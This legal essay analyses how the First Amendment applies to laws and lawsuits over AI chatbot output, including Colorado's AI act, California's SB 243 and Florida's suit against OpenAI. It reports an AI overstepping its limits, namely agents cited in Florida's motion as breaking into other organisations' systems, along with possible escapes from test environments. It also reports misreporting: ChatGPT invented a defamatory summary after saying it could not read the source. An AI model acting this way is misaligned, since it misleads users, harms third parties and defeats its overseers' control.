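Some output might not count as speech. Minnesota's brief cites the Third Circuit's 2026 decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* as holding that computer code for printing guns was not expressive. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, the government could regulate commands that a model sent directly to laboratory equipment more easily than it could regulate the model's answers.

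## Laws that require developers to shape a model's answers

An official can enforce Minnesota's nudification ban by looking at a single picture. Other laws require a developer to train, test or filter its model to change its answers in general, and a developer can violate them even if no single answer is unlawful. Suppose an employer has a model summarise 5,000 job applications, and the summaries describe men as having "led" projects slightly more often than women with the same experience. The disparity appears only when someone compares thousands of summaries, and to correct it the developer must change the model, which will alter many other summaries too.

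A duty to look for a known fault in a model's answers and reduce it is harder to classify than a ban on one kind of output. It resembles product safety law because it requires developers to address a fault without prescribing any wording. But unlike a brake repair, which shortens a car's stopping distance, fixing a model changes the text it produces. A court could reasonably treat the duty as a regulation of engineering or of speech.

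Whether such a law is better described as restricting speech or regulating design depends partly on how developers comply. xAI's complaint against Colorado lists several ways to reduce bias in a model. A developer can add the sentence "she worked as an engineer" to training data that already contains "he worked as an engineer". It can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every query, or filter answers before users see them. A duty to filter works much like a ban on particular outputs. A duty to change the training data suppresses no identifiable message, which helps the state argue that it is regulating design. But nobody can predict exactly which answers will change, so the state would find it harder to show that the law affects only the speech it needs to.

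### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, or legal or government services.

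The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Rejecting loan applicants because they are women is differential treatment, while a lending rule that never mentions sex but excludes more women than men may have a differential impact, even if the lender did not intend it. The act exempted the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

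Developers also had to document how they had tested for discrimination, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and report any discrimination by their system to the state's attorney general within ninety days of learning of it. Each violation could cost $20,000. A developer that met the documentation duties would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

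### What xAI claimed

xAI sued the attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. It argued that every choice it makes in designing Grok is expressive, and quoted one of Grok's published instructions, which tells the model not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated.

xAI argued that Colorado's act was content based because it applied to answers about job applicants and borrowers but not to answers about protein folding, and viewpoint based because of its diversity exemption. The company also made a compelled speech claim, relying on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI said it would have to retrain Grok to express Colorado's idea of fairness, and that Grok's users would receive "sanitized" answers.

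If Grok's answers are speech, the content claim is probably right, but the compelled speech claim needs more support. The complaint compares how different chatbots answer questions about gun control and what they draw when asked for a picture of a pope. It also reports that, of four chatbots, only Grok told a user to drive rather than walk to a petrol station 100 feet away, and suggests that the others have an "eco-bias". The others may instead have failed to account for the car needing the petrol. None of these answers determines whether anyone gets a job or a loan. xAI would need to show an answer about an applicant or a borrower that it wanted Grok to give but the act would have forbidden.

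In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, written for the Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) compares the diversity exemption to the law in *Chiles*, which let counsellors support one choice but not the other. The comparison is imperfect because, under the act, a model could argue that diversity programmes are unjust or overdue without either opinion being algorithmic discrimination. The exemption also covered expanding a pool of applicants, not choosing among them, a limit that Inserra leaves out when he quotes it. But a recommendation to advertise a job at a women's college is advice, and the state treated it more favourably than some advice in the other direction. A judge who regards software's recommendations as speech, as Judge Caproni did in the RealPage case, might find that difference troubling.

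xAI's objection to the required reports is stronger. A developer that describes how it reduced discrimination has to decide what counts as discrimination, and there are many competing measures. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that some of them conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect credit score generally cannot mean the same thing for both groups and also make each kind of mistake, rejecting good borrowers and accepting bad ones, equally often in both. A developer has to choose between these goals, and explaining that choice looks like the opinions that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.* Publishing the error rates themselves would be much more like stating a fact.

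### The defence that the act governed decisions

Colorado never defended the act in court, and Weiser's office declined to comment on the lawsuit to The Colorado Sun. Weiser had called the act "really problematic" in August 2025. Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, had objected that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent".

The state could still have argued that the act regulated decisions about jobs and loans, not opinions. A discriminatory refusal to hire is illegal whether or not software recommends it. That ties the recommendation to a separate unlawful act, one of the two situations in which *Chiles* treats speech as incidental to conduct. The act also excluded chatbots that answered questions under a policy against discriminatory content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Under that exclusion, Grok could have given users any answer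 about affirmative action.

Older cases support this defence. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from listing job advertisements under separate headings for men and women. The newspaper was not the employer, and it called the headings its own editorial judgment, but they helped employers discriminate illegally. An AI developer that sells a hiring tool is in a similar position. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Court gave reduced protection to a false credit report that an agency had sent to five subscribers, partly because it concerned no public issue. A model's private assessment of one borrower is closer to that report than to a newspaper column.

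xAI could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) in reply. The Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and said that creating and passing on information is speech. The Colorado act also applied before any employer had discriminated, and covered "any content" that someone used as a basis for a consequential decision. That could include a list of interview questions. xAI's own example was a spreadsheet of applicants' names, law schools and grades, which a judge might use to hire a clerk. The example proves little, because reasonable care would require almost nothing of a developer whose product posed no foreseeable risk of discrimination.

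xAI also complained that the act covered "raw statistical imbalances". That overlooks the word "unlawful" in the definition, which the state could read as excluding any imbalance that other laws allow. On that reading, the state had a good defence for systems that score or rank people, and a weaker one for a general chatbot whose prose an employer happens to consult. Since scoring systems were the act's main target, xAI would have struggled to have the whole act struck down on its face.

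### Intervention, pause and repeal

On 24 April the federal government joined xAI's case, claiming that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. The Justice Department (2026) objected to both the diversity exemption and the duty to prevent unintended disparities. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the results were equal across groups. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), this was the Trump administration's first court challenge to a state's power to regulate AI.

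The equal protection claim does not depend on whether a model's output is speech, and it would apply equally to decisions a personnel officer made with a calculator. Its reasoning would also extend to federal employment law, which has restricted unjustified disparate impact since 1971. A ruling on that ground would not have resolved whether most other output mandates are constitutional.

The court did not issue a ruling. Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department agreed to pause the case while legislators rewrote the act, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, and it requires transparency, documentation and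 certain consumer rights. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains that the new law drops the detailed impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Chung's order also protects companies from enforcement of any replacement passed in the same session. Weiser cannot act on violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until twenty-eight days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The case was still open in mid-November, with no request from xAI on the docket.

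The repeal may have ended some or all of the dispute. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that SB 26-189 removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged. xAI could amend its complaint to challenge the remaining documentation and notice requirements, but those are ordinary compelled disclosures. A ruling on them would not settle whether a state can require a developer to change its model's answers.

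### Federal pressure on a model's answers

In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump accused states of requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". He cited Colorado's act, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides a state law that makes models alter truthful outputs.

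An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The FTC theory would be that a state cannot require a company to deceive its customers, and that altering a model to give less truthful answers deceives them.

That theory works best for answers that are plainly true or false. If a state ordered chatbots to misreport a crime statistic, the order would be easy to challenge under both the First Amendment and federal consumer law. The theory is harder to apply to predictions about job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Removing that penalty would not have made the tool less truthful. In other cases, equalising the results for two groups can make predictions less accurate,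 so a court would need evidence about the particular system.

The federal theory also has a First Amendment problem. If the FTC penalised a developer because officials thought its model's answers were ideologically distorted, the developer could make much the same objection that xAI made to Colorado's act. The administration has continued to use that act as its example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 proposal aimed at state AI laws named the act, although Colorado had already repealed it.

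### When the government is the buyer

An earlier order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

If Congress imposed the second principle on every chatbot sold to the public, the law would almost certainly be viewpoint based, since the principle singles out one set of ideas as a dogma. The government has much more freedom as a customer. An agency that commissions a training manual can decide what the manual says, and an author who dislikes the terms can turn down the work. Similarly, an agency can insist that the model its staff use give balanced answers, or even defend the agency's policies.

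The government's freedom to set terms for the models it buys has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme the government was paying for. By the same reasoning, an agency could set terms for the model it buys but could not make the developer retrain the chatbot it sells to everyone else. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that a county could not simply end a rubbish hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its officials. A developer with a government contract would have similar protection if its executives criticised the government.

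The agency's product is harder to separate from the public's with AI than with a manual, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it to many customers. The developer can keep the two separate by giving the government's version its own system prompt and filters. But if an agency demanded changes that required retraining, the developer might find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. A court would then have to decide whether the government had demanded that result or the company had made a business choice.

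### California's duty to prevent self-harm content

California's SB 243 requires operators of AI companions to maintain a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". An operator without one may not let its chatbot talk to users. The protocol includes a crisis-line referral, and the rest of it must affect what the chatbot says. The duty covers adults as well as children.

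Read literally, the phrase covers any discussion of suicide. A chatbot would have to avoid discussing a user's grief over her brother's suicide, or the plot of *Hamlet*. The law would then be content based but viewpoint neutral, because it would exclude pleas to stay alive as well as encouragement to die. It would also be badly designed, because crisis counsellors learn to ask people directly whether they are thinking of suicide, and a chatbot that changed the subject could leave someone feeling more alone.

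A court would more likely read the phrase to cover content that encourages or assists self-harm. That reading fits the law's purpose much better, but it makes the viewpoint problem worse. The law would let a chatbot tell a user that life is worth living but not that it isn't. After *Chiles*, an operator could argue that California, like Colorado, lets a speaker support only one choice. The state's more convincing answer is that instructions for a method of suicide express no viewpoint. It could also answer that urging a particular person in crisis to act is different from arguing about the ethics of suicide.

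The Minnesota Supreme Court drew a similar line in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). Melchert-Dinkel had posed online as a sympathetic nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide, because it could cover people who merely expressed a view. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide and held that words alone can count as assistance if they enable a person to commit suicide. California could use the same reasoning to defend its duty where it covers instructions given to someone who has said he wants to die.

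The duty is harder to defend when the conversation is about policy or a lawful choice. California lets some terminally ill adults obtain drugs to end their lives, and its statute says that this is not suicide. A filter that an operator uses to comply with the duty may miss this distinction and block an accurate explanation of the law to a dying patient, even though the duty was not meant to affect her.

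### A process duty and a content duty

SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing self-harm content, but it doesn't require them to block every instance. If a filter misses a message despite careful design and testing, the operator can argue that it complied. A flat ban on chatbots producing self-harm content would instead encourage the same overblocking as Minnesota's nudification ban.

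Courts do not automatically apply a more lenient test to a process duty. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court applied strict scrutiny to the required reports because companies had to judge for themselves what harms children, whereas SB 243 specifies the harmful subject. A court could still treat the protocol as a content rule because its purpose is to stop certain words from reaching users.

The process therefore helps the law pass the test more than it helps the law avoid it. The operator can choose its own methods, and can let its chatbot discuss suicide supportively while blocking instructions. A duty limited to process would be safer still. For example, a state could require operators to run simulated conversations with users in crisis and publish how often the chatbot gave a suicide method, without setting a permitted rate. The operator would be reporting facts about its own product, much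 as companies report their emissions under the climate law that the Ninth Circuit let California enforce. Such a law might improve chatbots less, since an operator could publish a poor result and change nothing.

### What *Paxton* allows for minors

States often try to avoid these problems by limiting a rule to children. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* supports such rules for sexual material but for very little else. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion relied on *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which let the state punish a shopkeeper for selling sexual magazines to a sixteen-year-old. Thomas reasoned that if a state may keep such material from children, it may use the ordinary means of asking customers for proof of age. Adults may still see the material, but they can be required to prove their age first.

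A state could therefore require an age check before a chatbot produces sexually explicit role-play that would be obscene for minors. SB 243 requires less. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images, most of which would fall within *Ginsberg*, and to stop the chatbot from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Such a statement might not be obscene, but the state could compare it to an adult soliciting a child, which is a crime.

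Under *Paxton*, a state still cannot treat everything harmful to children as if it were obscene. The Supreme Court rejected that idea for violent video games in *Brown*, and the *Paxton* majority did not overrule *Brown*. Information about suicide, drugs or eating disorders may hurt some teenagers, but it isn't sexual, so a rule against it would probably still face strict scrutiny. Limiting the rule to minors would help the state satisfy that test, because the interest in protecting children is compelling and adults could still get the information. A court would still ask whether the rule kept useful information from teenagers looking for help.

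The decision also gives states only limited support for requiring age checks on general-purpose chatbots. The Texas law covered websites because so much of their material was sexual. Few of a homework assistant's answers would be sexual, but adults would have to pass an age check to get any of them. Some people would stop asking about depression or debt if they first had to show identification. A check that appeared only when a user turned on explicit role-play would be much closer to what the Court approved.

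### Drafting choices that affect the test

A legislature that wants fairer hiring software can start by regulating employers. A law that forbids them to reject applicants for discriminatory reasons, with or without software, regulates conduct, so the state can defend it without settling whether AI output is speech. Extending liability to developers raises a harder First Amendment question, but the state can limit the constitutional risk by covering only products sold for scoring or ranking applicants. Colorado made strict scrutiny more likely by covering any content that somebody used as a basis for a decision, which let xAI present a law about hiring as a law about all of Grok's output.

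An exemption can expose a law to a First Amendment challenge as much as its main rule can. Colorado could have exempted any lawful effort to widen a pool of applicants, without mentioning diversity or historical discrimination. Employers could have recruited in the same places, and xAI would have lost most of its viewpoint claim. A self-harm law that exempts supportive conversations can raise the same problem. It is safer to define the forbidden output narrowly, as instructions or direct help to a person at risk, than to forbid the subject and exempt approved messages.

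A fault requirement also helps. Inserra notes that Texas's AI law punishes discrimination only where there is some intent to discriminate, so developers need not suppress lawful answers to guard against unexpected disparities. But much algorithmic discrimination is unintended, and such a law would probably not have covered the fault in Amazon's tool, which marked down women. A duty to correct serious disparities once the developer knows about them would cover more of these cases than an intent rule does, and would require less guesswork than Colorado's duty to foresee them.

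The state also has to decide who is liable when a developer and an employer both contribute to the harm. According to Bloomberg Government, the framework Polis released in March 2026 would have made the developer liable if a business used the tool as designed, and the business liable if it modified the tool or used it in a way the developer did not intend. That division would give the maker of a general chatbot less reason to censor its answers just because an employer might use them in hiring.

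## Lawsuits over what a chatbot said

A state that cannot forbid a kind of advice in advance may still let people sue when the advice injures them. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's ban on conversion therapy because a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury.

In a 2026 commentary on *Chiles*, the law professor Bernard Bell explains that that proof matters because a ban covers every patient, including those the therapy would not have harmed, while a malpractice jury decides only whether a therapist should have realised that the treatment was wrong for one patient. The patient also has to show what would have happened without the treatment, which may be very hard if the injury is a suicide attempt.

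The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. To defend its ban on AI therapy, Illinois has to justify forbidding helpful conversations as well as harmful ones. But if a chatbot told a man to stop taking his lithium and he was in hospital a week later, he would only have to prove his own claim in a lawsuit.

An award of damages is still a government penalty for speech, and the First Amendment can bar it even when the plaintiff proves injury. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of a Kansas church picketed a marine's funeral with anti-gay signs. A jury awarded the marine's father millions of dollars, partly for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the picketers because their signs mostly addressed public issues. The picketers also owed the father no duty like the one a therapist owes a patient. Much of the law on injuries from chatbots will depend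 on whether developers owe their users such a duty.

### A mushroom guide, a flight chart and a murder manual

In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. Product liability law makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. The court held that this law does not cover the ideas in a book, because the threat of liability without fault could stop people from sharing what they know. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy, so the negligence claim failed too.

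A chatbot's general explanation of how to tell chanterelles from their poisonous lookalikes resembles the mushroom guide in *Winter*. But the developer is in a weaker position than Putnam, which only distributed someone else's text. The developer built the system that composed the answer, and *Winter* did not decide what a careless author owes a reader. The comparison is weaker still if a user uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether she can eat it, because the chatbot then makes the identification that a field guide leaves to the reader.

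Courts have treated aeronautical charts differently, as products that can be defective. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The approach chart showed the descent from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, though one covered fifteen miles and the other three. All the words and figures were correct, but the Ninth Circuit accepted that the drawings made the chart defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court held a chart's publisher strictly liable even though the error was in a landing procedure the government had designed.

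The *Winter* court left these chart decisions in place, comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about using a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. An AI tool that calculates an insulin dose is more like a chart, since a patient uses the number without weighing it as an idea. Under *Brocklesby*, its developer could be liable for repeating an error from somebody else's database. The chart cases were decided under product liability law, not the First Amendment, so they do not show how far a state could extend their reasoning to ordinary conversation.

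*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) involved a manual for contract killers. A man followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book and had assisted this killer. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the families from suing it for aiding and abetting murder. The court stressed that the evidence of intent was unusual, and said that most publishers would face no such liability when a reader copied a crime from their work.

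That rule would cover a developer that sold a chatbot to help people commit murder, but usually not one whose general-purpose chatbot answered a murderer's factual questions. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The plaintiffs could avoid proving intent by alleging negligence, but would then have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used ChatGPT.

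### What Megan Garcia claimed

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death included claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Judge Conway let nearly all of them proceed, including claims against Google, which Garcia accused of helping to build the technology. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and she also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product.

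The judge held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore bring product liability claims over the app's failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas in the conversations. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, thinks this distinction is correct and says it avoids the First Amendment defence that media companies usually raise against design claims. Bambauer also points out that the judge called the chatbot's output "expressions" in the same opinion in which she doubted that it was expressive.

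In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) compares Garcia's claims to those in *Snyder*. Because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, he would treat the claims as content-based whatever Garcia called them, and he expects they would have failed strict scrutiny.

The missing age check shows that each view is partly right. A jury could find that the company should have checked ages even if it didn't disapprove of any particular sentence. But to prove that the missing check caused her son's death, Garcia would have had to show that the conversations harmed him, so the jury would have had to consider what the chatbot said. Lyons's argument is also too broad, because it would cover malpractice suits against talk therapists, whose treatment consists entirely of words. Justice Gorsuch did not suggest that patients must satisfy strict scrutiny before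 they can sue. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury decided either question.

### How far a duty should extend

On the negligence claim, Judge Conway reasoned that the company owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm. A duty that broad worries free speech advocates, since almost anything with a large audience will foreseeably hurt someone. Bambauer's earlier article, *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), examined how courts have limited the duty of care to keep most careless speech out of negligence law.

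A statute tells a developer what it must do, but a developer may learn what a duty of reasonable care requires only from a jury, years later. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Eugene Volokh gives the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticises teenage suicide. He does not think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable, and he argues that creators should not have to worry about liability for harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience.

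Liability could lead a developer to refuse to discuss a subject even if most conversations about it help users, because the developer pays for the harm while users receive most of the benefit. Suppose a developer expects one $5 million verdict for every 10 million conversations about suicide, or 50 cents a conversation. If it earns two cents from each, it would save money by refusing to discuss suicide.

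The case for liability is that without it, a bereaved family bears the loss, although the company designed the system and can change it. The idea also has a precedent in *Weirum v. RKO* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener who reached a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence because the station's broadcasts had created a foreseeable danger.

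Bloomberg Government reports that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, finds it repugnant to suggest that a minor has a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a machine. The law professor Mary Anne Franks makes the more useful legal point that calling something speech does not settle whether it is also incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. Her point helps families in the worst cases, but it does less for a family whose child received sympathetic but unwise answers, because the First Amendment has no general exception for bad advice.

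Foreseeability alone seems too loose a test for liability, but the argument for a duty is much stronger when a company has reason to know that a particular user is in danger. A playwright, by contrast, cannot know which members of the audience are suicidal. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. A duty to respond sensibly to such warnings would also interfere much less with other people's conversations than a duty to make every answer about suicide safe for everyone.

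Congress could change the tort law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 to apply product liability law to AI systems. The courts in *Winter* and *Garcia* had to work out for themselves what counts as a product. Such an act could settle that question for chatbots, but it could not remove a First Amendment defence.

### A false accusation that nobody believed

Defamation law is better suited to these disputes, because courts have spent sixty years adapting it to the First Amendment. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied it to ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about guns, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in from the complaint. When he then gave it a link, ChatGPT replied that it could not open it, but later produced a summary anyway.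 In that summary, the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the real lawsuit, of embezzling its money.

Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the link, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.
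- Walters had not proved fault. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable developer. As a public figure he also had to prove that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he could not.
- He had suffered no loss, and could not recover presumed or punitive damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew would make mistakes. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every false statement, however hard the developer had tried to prevent them. That is close to the liability without fault that the Supreme Court ruled out for publishers and broadcasters in *Gertz*.

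The decision gives disclaimers only limited power. The warnings mattered because of what else Riehl knew, including ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link. A newspaper could not escape liability by printing a notice that some of its stories might be wrong. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over AI search summaries stating that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company has a better case on this point because it says customers believed the summaries and cancelled contracts.

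A plaintiff can also prove the fault that Walters could not by showing that the developer had been told of the error. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, said that he told Meta its chatbot was falsely linking him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and that the chatbot continued to do so for months. Meta settled with him in August 2025. A duty to correct a specific error after a complaint is much narrower than a duty never to make errors, although a developer may find it hard to remove a false association from a model completely.

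### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 after prosecutors reviewed the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). His comparison leaves out intent. A person who answers factual questions is normally an accomplice only if he means to help with the crime.

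On 1 June Uthmeier filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection law. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit is likely to be a model for other plaintiffs.

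Florida's counts against OpenAI vary widely in how much they threaten speech. One alleges that OpenAI collected personal data from children under thirteen without their parents' consent, which has little to do with what ChatGPT may say. The advertising claims are also fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The state objects to OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and to advertisements that show it handling complex tasks without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI could point to the warnings that helped it against Walters. Florida could answer that the advertisements gave people a different impression.

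The design claims are more vulnerable. One alleged defect is that "harmful information such as tips on eating disorders, self-harm, and mass murder" is readily available, and a court cannot identify that defect without examining what ChatGPT says. Another is that ChatGPT presents itself as having human emotions. The state calls its first-person pronouns and emotive language deceptive, though many people see the word "I" in a machine's replies without believing the machine is a person.

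Florida's suit also lacks much of the proof that made malpractice claims acceptable in *Chiles*. To show deception, the state need only prove that a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. It can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without identifying anyone injured by a particular answer. The negligence and design counts require proof of causation, but the state alleges harm to Floridians in general, and several of the users it describes, including Adam Raine, lived elsewhere. Bell observes that courts are more receptive to individuals seeking compensation for specific harms than to governments seeking penalties and orders.

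OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit against the company to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court because the claims arose under state law, even though some relied on a violation of a federal statute (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

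### Orders that stop a model before it speaks

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT while the case continues. It would also limit ChatGPT's first-person language and end features that prolong conversations to keep users engaged. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

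An injunction against speech can be a prior restraint, but an award of damages is not. A jury that awards damages can consider the actual words and injury, while a temporary injunction takes effect before a trial has established that the company did anything wrong. A company that disobeys an injunction may also be unable to defend itself by arguing that the injunction was unconstitutional. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court rejected that defense and upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers, including Martin Luther King Jr., who had defied an injunction without first asking a court to lift it.

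Florida relies partly on public nuisance law, which lets a state stop activities that endanger the community. The state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Calling OpenAI a nuisance will not exempt Florida's case from the First Amendment. Minnesota officials had used a public nuisance law to shut down the newspaper in *Near*. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a Texas nuisance law that let judges bar cinemas from showing future films not yet found obscene because they had shown obscene ones before.

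The state's best answer is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to them. Florida's motion similarly cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked other organisations' computer systems. Because breaking into a computer is conduct, an order requiring OpenAI to contain its agents during training and testing would be fairly easy to defend.

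The request to block new models goes further unless the court defines the guardrails narrowly. If an outside reviewer could reject a model because of its answers about vaccines or suicide, OpenAI would need approval before releasing the model, much as the film exhibitors in *Freedman* needed approval before showing a film. The review would then need safeguards similar to those required in *Freedman*, including quick decisions. A review limited to whether an agent can escape its test environment would raise far fewer objections.

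Keeping minors off ChatGPT would block help with algebra as well as conversations about self-harm. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on using social media, even though it applied only to registered sex offenders, because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. Minors have somewhat weaker rights, but *Brown* still protects their access to most material that is not sexual. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner 2026) notes that OpenAI could also propose a milder remedy, since it launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August.

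Florida argues that OpenAI can hardly object, because its leaders have publicly called for outside limits. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote in its motion, which Stan quotes. The leaders' statements may help the state show that the risks are serious. But asking legislators for regulation does not waive the right to challenge a particular court order, and OpenAI cannot waive the rights of a Florida teenager who wants to keep using ChatGPT.
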